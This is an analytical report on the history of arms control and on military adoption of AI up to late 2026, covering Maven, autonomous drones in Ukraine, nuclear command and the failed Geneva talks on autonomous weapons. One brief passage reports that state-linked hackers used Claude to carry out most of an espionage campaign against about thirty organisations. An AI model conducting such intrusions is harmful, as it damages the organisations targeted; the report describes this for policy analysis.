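Rockets became easier to limit as they matured. In 1964, when the superpowers discussed a freeze on missiles, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme. The United States demanded inspections of both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and launched from well-known centres. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

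Satellites became harder to limit. In 1966 American analysts thought the Soviet Union would find it extremely difficult to hide a programme to put bombs in orbit. A decade later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Satellites had also become so important to the armed forces that letting inspectors near them was a serious risk.

An early agreement is therefore easier to check than a later one if the technology goes on to spread through the economy, but harder if its military and civilian versions have not yet separated. The theory gives no general reason to act as early as possible.

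The theory also has trouble with biotechnology, which has been in its worst group for arms control since the 1950s. States nevertheless agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The theory's supporters count the convention in their favour because it has no proper verification. That is a fair criticism of the convention, but a prediction is hard to test if both a treaty and the absence of one count as support for it.

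### Value, horror and the number of states

Scharre and Lamberth attribute the success or failure of arms control to several conditions. States must first want a limit. They weigh a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", which includes cruel injuries, harm to civilians and the risk of setting off a war or an arms race. Military value matters most. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical weapons but also far more useful, and of the two, only chemical weapons are under a near-universal ban.

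The limit must also be workable, with a clear line between what is allowed and what is forbidden, armies able to obey it, and a way for governments to check whether others are obeying. It is more workable when fewer states need to take part. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* gives an example of a rule that armies could not reliably obey. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany both refrained from bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German aircraft that had flown off course bombed central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed.

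An unfinished weapon meets some of these conditions well and others poorly. It is easy to give up but hard to judge, which is Collingridge's dilemma. Governments also have to write rules for a weapon that will change, so Scharre and Lamberth recommend banning an intended effect, as the laser protocol did, and leaving out technical details.

Watts drew a similar list of six criteria from the history of the laws of war: a weapon's effectiveness, its novelty, how widely armed forces have deployed it, whether military doctors can treat the wounds it causes, how far it upsets the existing order, and its public notoriety. Wide deployment makes a weapon hard to regulate, while novelty has helped regulation in some cases and not in others. This suggests that early bans benefit from the weapon's lack of deployment but gain little from its novelty.

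Fear of retaliation may also be less effective at upholding early bans. Lamberth and Scharre consider it the main reason states keep agreements in wartime. They cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. If nobody has a weapon, the first country to build it can use it for a while without facing the same weapon in return. In 1915, Britain first attacked with chlorine about five months after Germany did.

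Lists like these are useful for comparing cases but weak as predictions. They don't weight the conditions, so almost any result fits them afterwards. Scharre and Lamberth concede that judgements about which weapons are inhumane are "path-dependent and not always logical". They also drew their conditions partly from the cases they use as illustrations.

### Campaigning without victims

Campaigns against weapons usually depend on outrage at what the weapons have done. Before anyone has used a weapon, campaigners have no victims to show, and its defenders can dismiss the danger as hypothetical. Scholars who have compared the early rules on explosive bullets, bombing from the air and blinding lasers find that campaigners get around this by comparing the new weapon to one that people already condemn.

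The ICRC, for example, compared lasers with the gas of the First World War. Other opponents of lasers pointed out in 1992 that many countries still executed people, but none still blinded them as a punishment.

In 1868, governments and their officers had only to persuade each other to give up explosive bullets. Modern campaigns have to reach people outside government, who may first have to be convinced that the weapon is possible.

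On this account, states should be most willing to ban a new weapon early if it resembles one already condemned and causes an injury that people can easily picture. Gas resembled poison, expanding bullets resembled exploding ones, and blinding by laser resembled blinding by gas. The account explains much less about missiles on the seabed or interceptors in orbit, which superpower officials discussed mainly in terms of cost, detection and military advantage.

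Revulsion also has to outweigh military need. The bombing of cities horrified many people in the first half of the twentieth century, but governments did it anyway in colonial wars and again when they thought their survival was at stake.

According to the same scholars, a promising weapon is not always harder to ban. A country may support a ban because it expects the weapon to work and fears that it would weaken the country's position. Britain supported renewing the balloon ban in 1907 for this reason.

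### Counting the attempts

There are so few early agreements that anyone can find a case to support a favourite theory, so several researchers have collected larger sets. Canfil combines studies of weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems with data on anticipatory agreements since 1850. A record of agreements can show when states made them, but it contains little evidence of how often they tried and failed.

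Scharre and Lamberth's table includes failures. Each of its 44 entries, some of which group several treaties, lists a date, legal status, type of restriction, motive and success. They mark six entries as failed or unsuccessful, three as short-lived and three as having an unknown result. They rate most of the others successful, at least in part or for a time. They mark only one entry, the attempts to ban submarines in 1899 and 1921–22, as never ratified.

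The number of failures is probably low because failed attempts are harder to find. The table omits Vannevar Bush's proposal for a hydrogen bomb test ban, the 1970 proposals on multiple warheads, the draft treaty on radiological weapons, the American plan of 1932 to abolish bombers and Russia's 1899 proposal to freeze the design of firearms. Adding these five would raise failures from 6 of 44 attempts (14%) to 11 of 49 (22%), and a historian could surely find more.

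Studies also define success differently. Scharre and Lamberth count anti-satellite weapons as a success because the United States and the Soviet Union tacitly held back from deploying them. The 24-technology study counts the same weapons as a failure because repeated talks produced no treaty. Anyone who combined the two datasets without noticing this would count the same history as evidence for opposite conclusions.

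The largest of these collections comes from Uppsala University. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 treaties from 1817 to 2021 by their level of oversight. At the highest level, an independent body checks compliance. Below that, states report on themselves or may only raise concerns with each other. About 50 of the treaties, nearly 40%, have no oversight. States made 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the following decade.

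Wan and colleagues regard treaties without oversight as fragile, and some are, but the text of a treaty doesn't always show how well states can monitor it. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s had no inspectors because governments could watch each other's shipyards. Coe and Vaynman would expect states to leave out inspections in such a case.

Neither the Uppsala analysis nor Scharre and Lamberth's table sorts agreements by how mature the weapon was, so neither can show whether early agreements succeed more often than late ones.

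Kreps's *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements* partly remedies the lack of failed proposals in the record. Its dataset lists arms control agreements proposed since 1945, with the dates, if any, when they were signed and took effect, so it can include treaties that stalled. Ideas that officials rejected in private are much harder to find. If officials had followed Lovett's suggestion and destroyed all the papers on the 1952 hydrogen bomb proposal, historians might never have counted it as a missed opportunity.

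### Did states ban only what they did not want?

Lamberth and Scharre's examples of successful early restrictions cover blinding lasers, biological weapons, environmental warfare, nuclear weapons on the seabed or in space, and military bases in Antarctica or on the Moon. Biological weapons are a doubtful example of early restriction, since the United States had produced and stockpiled them before it renounced them in 1969. Most of the other items offered armed forces little they could not get another way.

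This creates a selection problem. If governments ban only weapons they don't want, the bans will hold but make no difference. For example, 80 of 100 possible weapons might be so disappointing that no army would deploy them. If states banned 10 of those 80 and none of the 20 useful ones, every ban would hold, but no army would deploy the 70 disappointing weapons that weren't banned either.

To find out what a ban achieved, researchers need to compare the banned weapon with a similar one that stayed legal. For example, they could compare missiles on the seabed, which were banned, with radiological weapons.

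The selection problem can also make a ban look less effective than it was. If a treaty stops states from testing a weapon, the weapon may never become useful, and later writers may conclude that it was always worthless. It is fairer to judge a ban by what officials believed when they agreed to it. By that standard, the convention on environmental warfare did require a sacrifice from the US Air Force, which believed that rainmaking worked.

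States' conduct after a restriction ends is another test of how much it had held them back. American conduct since the ABM Treaty ended in 2002 suggests that the treaty had held back ground-based defences more than interceptors in orbit.

Researchers can't run this test on a ban that is still in force, and some of their methods leave out the most successful bans. For example, the 24-technology study covers only technologies that states have armed themselves with, so it would omit any class of weapons that an early ban had stopped from ever existing.

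## How slowly are armed forces adopting AI?

Armed forces have adopted AI quickly for sorting intelligence and choosing targets, and much more slowly for weapons that operate without a pilot. By September 2026 more than 100,000 people in the US military were using Maven Smart System, which helps officers plan strikes, while most drones in Ukraine still depended on their pilots' skill. Hackers working for governments have begun to use AI, though states keep most of that work secret. No government is known to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

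### Why inventing a technology is not enough

Armed forces adopt a technology by buying it, training with it and reorganising around it. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argued in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power* that a new way of fighting spreads slowly if it is expensive or requires an organisation to change. Under this "adoption-capacity theory", expense keeps out poor countries, while reorganisation is hardest for old and successful forces with established career paths. It is easier for forces that experiment a lot or have recently been through an upheaval. Aircraft carriers required both money and reorganisation, so few navies have used them well. The theory suggests that software for speeding up an existing headquarters' work should spread sooner than drones that replace the aircraft senior officers built their careers on.

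*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, builds on this theory. Jake Steckler, a former US Army aviation officer, drew on his service and on interviews with people in the Pentagon, the Ukrainian armed forces, arms companies and universities. The study uses autonomous drones as its test case and sorts the barriers to their adoption into eight groups. Most are forms of organisational friction, meaning the procurement rules, habits, testing, training and integration work that delay adoption after a technology exists.

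| Barrier | Example | Expected effect of a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best object-detection models perform about 30% worse on small onboard computers than in the laboratory | More money and talent, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | The Army treated drones as helpers for its helicopters | Causes trouble early, then gives way |
| Bureaucratic processes | A programme to field thousands of drones delivered hundreds | Shrinks quickly |
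| Political obstacles | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone | Among the first to fall |
| Industrial challenges | Chinese drones make up 90% of the US commercial market | Output rises, but shortages of batteries, rare earths and basic chips remain |
| Testing and evaluation | A drone helicopter flew within a year of its contract and waited six more for clearance | Faster, with some minimum of safety |
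| Integration | In 2024 a warship captain fighting the Houthis put off an AI update because of doubts about using it in combat | Still complex, however urgent the need |
| Human oversight | Pilots waited from five minutes to an hour for permission to fire | Some steps speed up, but commanders keep their authority |

Steckler's best example comes from the Army's helicopters. In Iraq in 2006 a brigade paired Apache attack helicopters with drones, and its commander said that missions succeeded up to 95% of the time, compared with 80% when the two worked separately. From 2014 the Army tried to repeat this with the Shadow, an ageing drone that could not fly in weather an Apache could handle. Units began deploying without their Shadows, but the Army kept the programme until 2025. In 2021 it named Steckler's own squadron its best aviation battalion, partly for persisting with the idea.

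In a total war against an equal, Steckler expects most of the eight barriers to shrink but not disappear. Ukraine used to take one or two years to test and approve a new drone, and can now do it in as little as two weeks. But urgency does not always help. The United States rushed the B-29 bomber into service in the Second World War and lost more of them to engine trouble than to enemy fire. Troops in Iraq waited years for vehicles that could survive roadside bombs, despite urgent requests.

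The study explains convincingly why adoption is slow, but it doesn't measure how slow. Its forecast about a major war rests on historical analogies. Steckler also acknowledges that the case studied is one of the hardest, because software needs no factories or batteries. Paul Scharre gives a similar explanation for slow adoption in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026): bureaucracy, slow purchasing and military culture. Scharre expects AI to change warfare over decades and says ethical rules are not holding adoption back.

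### Maven and the war in Iran

Decision-support systems analyse data and suggest targets or plans to the people who make the decisions. The best documented is Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir. It puts drone video, satellite images, radar and intelligence reports on a single map and draws boxes around possible targets. The user can pick one, compare the aircraft available to attack it, order the strike and watch the result. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the American command for the Middle East was feeding it data from 179 sources in 2024.

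Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in April 2017, had a slow start. The first algorithms, sent to Somalia, processed each frame of video separately. This made the boxes around detected objects flicker on and off, and analysts soon stopped using the algorithms. Google, an early partner, left in 2018 after its employees protested. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book about the project, told Hendrix (2026, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*) that the technology was still "extremely shonky for years after that".

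Maven has grown quickly. It had about 20,000 users in May 2025 and 50,000 in January 2026, and the war with Iran then helped push the number past 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March the deputy defense secretary ordered that it become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Nine years after its founding, Maven is no longer an experiment, though the number of users doesn't show how much each of them relies on it.

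Maven reportedly raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and then to 5,000 after engineers added Claude, Anthropic's language model. Steckler attributes the numbers to an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images. CSIS traces the same tenfold and fivefold gains to an anonymous official of that agency in Manson's book. All these figures therefore seem to come from one unnamed person, whose agency produced some of Maven's image-recognition models.

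The numbers also measure how many targets staff could process, not how many the military struck. At 5,000 a day, the military could have processed 190,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran. It struck a little over 13,000, or about 7% of that.

The 13,000 figure comes from a White House accounting of 8 April 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Stanley has repeatedly cited it as evidence of what Maven can do. But the Pentagon declined to give Breaking Defense specific examples of what the activity had produced in Iran (*‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, 2026). It did release usage figures, which show that Maven's language models at one point processed about 20 billion tokens (fragments of text) in a day. Al-Monitor (2026) could only assume that Maven was central to the pace of the strikes.

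American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day. Manson said this "doesn't have to be because of AI", and CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* supports the point. Those first strikes came from a target list the military had kept for a long time. After the tenth day the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, because aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. CSIS thinks staff were also adding new targets more slowly, because they had to identify and check each one, which is the work Maven is supposed to speed up.

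Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, calculates that Israel struck about 478 targets a day in the first 23 days of its 2023 bombing of Gaza. The American average in Iran was lower, at about 342, so the pace there was not unprecedented. This is only a rough comparison, and it doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because Israel was also using AI to suggest targets.

These totals don't show whether the targets were the right ones. On the first day, a strike destroyed a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. Breaking Defense reported that outdated intelligence was apparently to blame. Nobody has shown publicly that Maven contributed, and air forces made such mistakes long before AI. But a faster system can also act on outdated intelligence sooner. More broadly, Steckler judges that the faster strikes brought no strategic success and did not change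 how the United States fights.

Exercises that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps held in 2023 and 2024 provide better evidence of Maven's value. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. An exercise is easier than a war, but even a much smaller reduction in staff would matter to a headquarters.

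Maven still faces obstacles. It needs secure data centres because the Pentagon cannot train models on classified data in commercial ones, and in September officials were still asking Congress to fund more of them. In early 2026 the Pentagon also had a dispute with Anthropic, which refused to drop its limits on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that on classified networks he could not "just turn on a few other models that easily".

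The Trump administration wants the armed forces to adopt AI faster. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published a strategy calling for an "AI-first" force "across all components, from front to back". In June Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to speed up as well (Weaver 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). These documents are good evidence of intent, but presidents and defense secretaries have been ordering faster procurement since the 1960s, and according to an Army history, those reforms brought only minor improvements.

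### Drones and their pilots

Drones account for more than 95% of battlefield strikes, according to Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov (Thomas 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). The figure covers drones of every kind, most of them steered by a person through a camera, so it doesn't show that robots have taken over the war. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. Many units have also gone back to using cables, because a drone that trails an optical fibre can't lose its signal to jamming.

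AI can also help drones withstand jamming. With terminal guidance, the pilot picks a target and the drone keeps flying towards it even if the radio link fails. A Ukrainian company called The Fourth Law sells a module that does this for about $300. A March 2025 CSIS report, which Steckler cites, found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, though their precision remained low.

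At an invented price of $500 per drone, reaching one target costs about $3,300 if 15% of drones get through. An $800 drone with a 75% chance of getting through lowers that to about $1,070. An army that loses most of its drones to jamming therefore has good reason to buy the module, even without an order from the top.

LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), a Ukrainian report, finds that both armies in the war are using more drones with AI and that jamming may be losing its effect. In *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. Now without an operator"), a Ukrainian soldier told Мартищенко that the AI can spot a target a kilometre away, before the pilot sees it, and steer towards it. УНН's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку*, another Ukrainian report, concludes more cautiously that AI cannot yet fully replace the operator. Both accounts can be true, because a drone may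 fly the last kilometre by itself after a person has launched it, flown it to the area and decided to attack.

Such a drone is an autonomous weapon if it finds a vehicle and attacks without a person's approval. If the pilot selects the target, terminal guidance only helps carry out that choice, as it has in guided missiles for decades. Steckler's much stricter definition requires a drone to navigate, decide and carry out complex operations without human control, and no drone that meets it has been adopted at scale. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapon" means, which makes any count of these weapons unreliable.

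Some weapons have met the looser definition for a long time. Since 1980 American warships have carried Phalanx, a gun that can detect and shoot at incoming missiles automatically. Israel's Harpy, in service since the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it. Neither needs modern AI, because a fast missile over the sea or a working radar is easy to recognise, unlike a soldier trying to surrender. Even simple automation can go wrong. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq, and Scharre writes that after the second incident the Americans effectively took the system offline for the rest of the invasion.

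The United States has found it hard to buy drones in bulk, autonomous or not. In 2023 the Biden administration launched Replicator to field thousands of drones within two years. By August 2025 it had delivered hundreds, mostly a model that costs about $100,000 and had performed poorly in Ukraine. One exception is LUCAS, a cheap attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. A small company called SpektreWorks won a $30 million contract for it in the summer of 2025, and the drone was flying in combat less than a year later.

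On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. Each service will also create career paths for robotics (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*), a change that would matter more than the money under Horowitz's theory. The command is still a plan, and its organisers want it to begin work by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Such a command needs a law from Congress, though the organisers noted that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

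### Cyber operations and nuclear command

Automated cyber weapons are older than today's AI. Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, had spread by itself to computers in some 150 countries by 2010, according to Scharre. In 2017, Russia's NotPetya caused about $10 billion in damage worldwide. Both followed instructions that people had written in advance, whereas an AI agent can explore an unfamiliar network and choose its next step.

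Governments are already using such agents for spying. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations. Claude carried out most of the operation, which breached a few of them. Military cyber units keep the extent of their own use secret. They probably face fewer obstacles than drone units, since they need no factories and can install a new model in days, but they still have to worry about their code spreading too far.

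Automation also came early to nuclear command and control. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system meant to pass on launch orders if a first strike killed the leadership. By most accounts it required a few officers in a bunker to act, and Russia is thought to have kept it. The United States plans to use AI to sort warning data and speed up planning. General Anthony Cotton, who then led its nuclear forces, said in 2024 that AI must never make the decisions. The Pentagon's 2022 nuclear review had already required a person to take part in every step critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

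That rule still allows AI to influence the decision. If AI filters the radar and satellite data, a president could make the decision personally but base it on a false alarm. Early-warning systems have long used computers to process signals, so outsiders would find it hard to tell when those systems had started using AI.

### What is known about China and Russia

Russia's adoption of drones is fairly visible because Ukrainians collect the wreckage. Russia and Ukraine both build millions of unmanned systems a year. Steckler reports that Russian drones, like Ukrainian ones, have carried Jetson processors, small computers from the American company Nvidia that can run AI on board. Russia gets them through grey-market dealers. Russia was also quicker to use drones with fibre-optic cables, which Ukrainian commanders had at first dismissed as primitive. A processor found in a wreck is evidence that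 the drone could have run target-recognition software, but not that it chose its own target.

China is harder to assess, because its forces have not fought a major war since 1979. They write a great deal about "intelligentised" warfare. In September 2025 they paraded uncrewed aircraft, submarines and ground robots through Beijing, but a parade can't show whether ordinary units know how to use them. Steckler cites a report that China trains soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data. Chinese officers are evidently paying attention to American adoption, since their military's official website has published an article on how Maven is changing the American forces (中国军网's *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型*).

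China's clearest advantage is industrial. It makes most of the world's small drones and many of the batteries and motors that other countries need to build their own. According to Horowitz's theory, this solves the problem of paying for new technology but not the problem of reorganising to use it. There is no public evidence that China's large, hierarchical army can reorganise more easily than America's.

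### Which uses are still immature?

Military AI includes weapons that nobody can build yet, weapons that no force has deployed and weapons that armies have seldom used in combat. It also includes several systems that are mature by any standard.

| Use | Position in late 2026 | Still immature? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support for targeting | Deployed and used heavily in Iran | No |
| Automatic defence against missiles | Deployed for decades | No |
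| Drones that pursue a target chosen by a pilot | Deployed in Ukraine, though outnumbered by fully piloted ones | No |
| Drones that find and attack targets alone | Early reports of use in Ukraine | Yes, little used |
| Uncrewed escorts for fighter jets | First American live-fire test in July 2026 | Yes, not deployed |
| Cheap drone swarms with no pilot | Existing swarms still need at least one | Yes, nobody can yet build a reliable one |
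| AI agents for hacking | Used in espionage; military use secret | No for espionage, unknown for attacks |
| AI that decides on a nuclear launch | None known | Yes, not deployed |

The last two immature weapons in the table are immature for different reasons. Small drones cannot yet carry the computers and batteries they would need to fight without a pilot, and engineers are working hard to change that. Governments could already connect software to their nuclear missiles but have so far chosen not to.

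The least stable boundary is between drones that pursue a target chosen by a pilot and drones that choose their own. Both can use the same airframe, camera and processor, so an army could move from one to the other with a software update instead of another procurement programme. Its commanders would still have to trust the updated drones.

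## What have governments agreed on military AI so far?

No treaty deals specifically with military AI. The European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI both exempt defence, so armed forces are bound only by the general laws of war and their own policies. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. At their latest conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, they decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but left open whether it will be binding. Everything else governments have agreed on military AI is voluntary.

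### From a call for a ban to a draft text

In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots to seek a preemptive ban on autonomous weapons. It cited the ban on blinding lasers as proof that states could act in time. That November CCW members agreed to discuss the subject. They held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016 and then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group is open to every CCW member and works by consensus, so any government can block its reports.

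The group spent years arguing about basic terms. At one session, Russia and the United States objected even to references to human control, according to *Russia and US continue to block concrete measures*, an account by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. In 2019, CCW members endorsed eleven guiding principles, but these mostly restated existing law, such as the rule that people remain responsible for the weapons they use.

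Members have widened the group's task in small steps. In 2021 they told it to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" on lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS (GGE on LAWS, 2022). In 2023 they asked it for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", and CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties (2025) repeats that wording. The phrase "without prejudging its nature" allowed governments to work on the elements without accepting that they would end up in a treaty.

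The Dutch chair of the group turned the elements into a draft. In September 2025, 42 countries declared it a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). WILPF (2026), a women's peace organisation, reports that the number rose above 70 during a session in early 2026, with the additions including a group of African states. The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026.

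GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December, provisionally describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The September report excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the timing, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese article based on the official documents. This exclusion covers most military AI now in use. If an officer picks a target that Maven suggested, or a pilot locks a drone onto a vehicle, the weapon falls outside the definition.

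For weapons that meet the definition, the experts listed measures to help states obey the laws of war. Commanders should remain responsible, limit the kinds of target and the area, duration and scale of an operation, and be able to stop the weapon where feasible. States should also guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too much.

### Prohibit some, restrict the rest

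The 2013 campaign wanted to ban a whole class of weapon, but most supporters of a treaty now want to prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the others. The Red Cross would prohibit those that target people and those whose behaviour their users cannot predict. It would allow the rest within limits much like those the experts listed. Its proposal would ban a drone that searches a town for soldiers but still allow a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles.

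The arguments for the two prohibitions differ. Before an attack, commanders have to judge whether it will hit a military target and whether it will harm too many civilians, which they cannot do if they don't know what the weapon will attack. The argument against targeting people is moral. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, told NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that letting an algorithm decide who dies is "not something that you can fix with better technology".

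Governments can support the two-part approach and still disagree about how much it should prohibit. Japan told the United Nations in 2024 that states must not use weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war. Using such weapons is already illegal, so a treaty that banned only those would change little. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be a new rule and would restrict armies more. The Red Cross complained that the experts had agreed on neither of the prohibitions it had proposed and had only confirmed general principles. It said the ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was left out of the final text.

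### What the main governments wanted

In a 4 November working paper, the United States argued that a non-binding document would be best, because states could apply it without ratification and revise it as technology changed. It added that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It proposed five more years of work, with a first version by the end of 2029.

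Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a binding protocol drafted within a year, in 25 days of meetings. They said states should settle their remaining disagreements in negotiations instead of repeating old discussions. A less ambitious proposal gave states until 2028. Midway through the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

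Russia has long argued that existing law is enough. In Geneva it opposed any negotiations, and its head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to agree to them.

China's position is less clear. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but its definition covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody could stop once they had started, and few armies would want those. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), summarising the Guardian's reporting, describes China as open to a new protocol in November 2026. China has not had to show how strict a protocol it would accept, because Russia and the United States were already resisting one.

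Reports of France's and Germany's positions conflict. On 22 October both joined a call by 50 states for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which is also based on the Guardian. A month later the Guardian listed them, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey, among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement. France and Germany may have been willing to negotiate but unwilling to accept a binding agreement.

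The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes show how few states oppose negotiations. On 29 October 2026 its First Committee, in which every UN member has a vote, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on CCW members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. In 2025 the Assembly had asked only for work on the elements "with a view to future negotiation", as Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported.

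The American position has hardened. In December 2024, only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a General Assembly resolution calling for further consultations on autonomous weapons. That resolution was milder than the one put to a vote in 2026, and the United States changed presidents between the two votes.

### The last night in Geneva

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November with 128 countries entitled to a veto. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres, who had set 2026 as the deadline for action, asked delegates in a video message for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the conference never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

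*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the decision changed over the final two days. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. The last meetings were closed, but news reports match his account of the outcome.

| Time | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate | A binding protocol by 2028 |
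| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate", still disputed | A "protocol" or "instrument or instruments", still disputed |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A "protocol"; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol"; then the same without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate by consensus | "An instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
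| Saturday, by 3:30 | Elaborate by consensus | "An instrument" |

By two in the morning, the majority had given up any promise that the result would be binding. Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", the phrase Guterres had used, and the delegates removed both. They announced their compromise at about half past four.

Losing the word "protocol" probably matters more than losing "negotiate". In 2019 the General Assembly, at Russia's initiative, set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced one in 2024. That committee knew from the start that it was writing a treaty, while the experts on autonomous weapons do not know whether they are writing one.

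Accounts differ on how much blame the United States deserves. Løvold describes both governments as gradually weakening the text. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was filibustering, while the American delegates were looking for wording everyone could accept. Both accounts are plausible, since the United States opposed a binding mandate from the start but Russia was the one holding out at the end.

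### What the new mandate requires

日本時事新聞 reports that the conference's final document requires the expert group to write an instrument explaining which principles and requirements of the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and how states should carry them out. The group will also consider whether the law needs further development. It must then recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether CCW members should adopt it as a binding protocol.

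The group will meet for ten days a year, with 2027 sessions on 1–5 March and 30 August–3 September. The chair will brief the annual meeting of CCW members that November, and the group will report to the 2028 meeting. The 2028 deadline matches the less ambitious protocol proposal, and the ten days a year match the American proposal.

A government that opposes a new protocol will have at least two chances to block it. The experts need consensus to recommend one in 2028, and members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) would then need consensus to adopt it. CCW members last agreed on a new protocol in 2003.

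The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty. One campaigner told NPR the mandate was a "nothing burger", and the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

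The group has made some progress since 2021, moving from discussing possible measures to listing elements and now to writing an instrument. But this took five years, and the dispute over prohibitions is no closer to being resolved. If the instrument repeats the September report, it will mostly describe what careful armed forces say they already do.

### Declarations and summits

Other agreements cover more of military AI but require less of governments. In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it say they will review new weapons for legality, test them, train the people who use them and keep the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. The first version also called for human control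 over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that sentence before other governments signed up.

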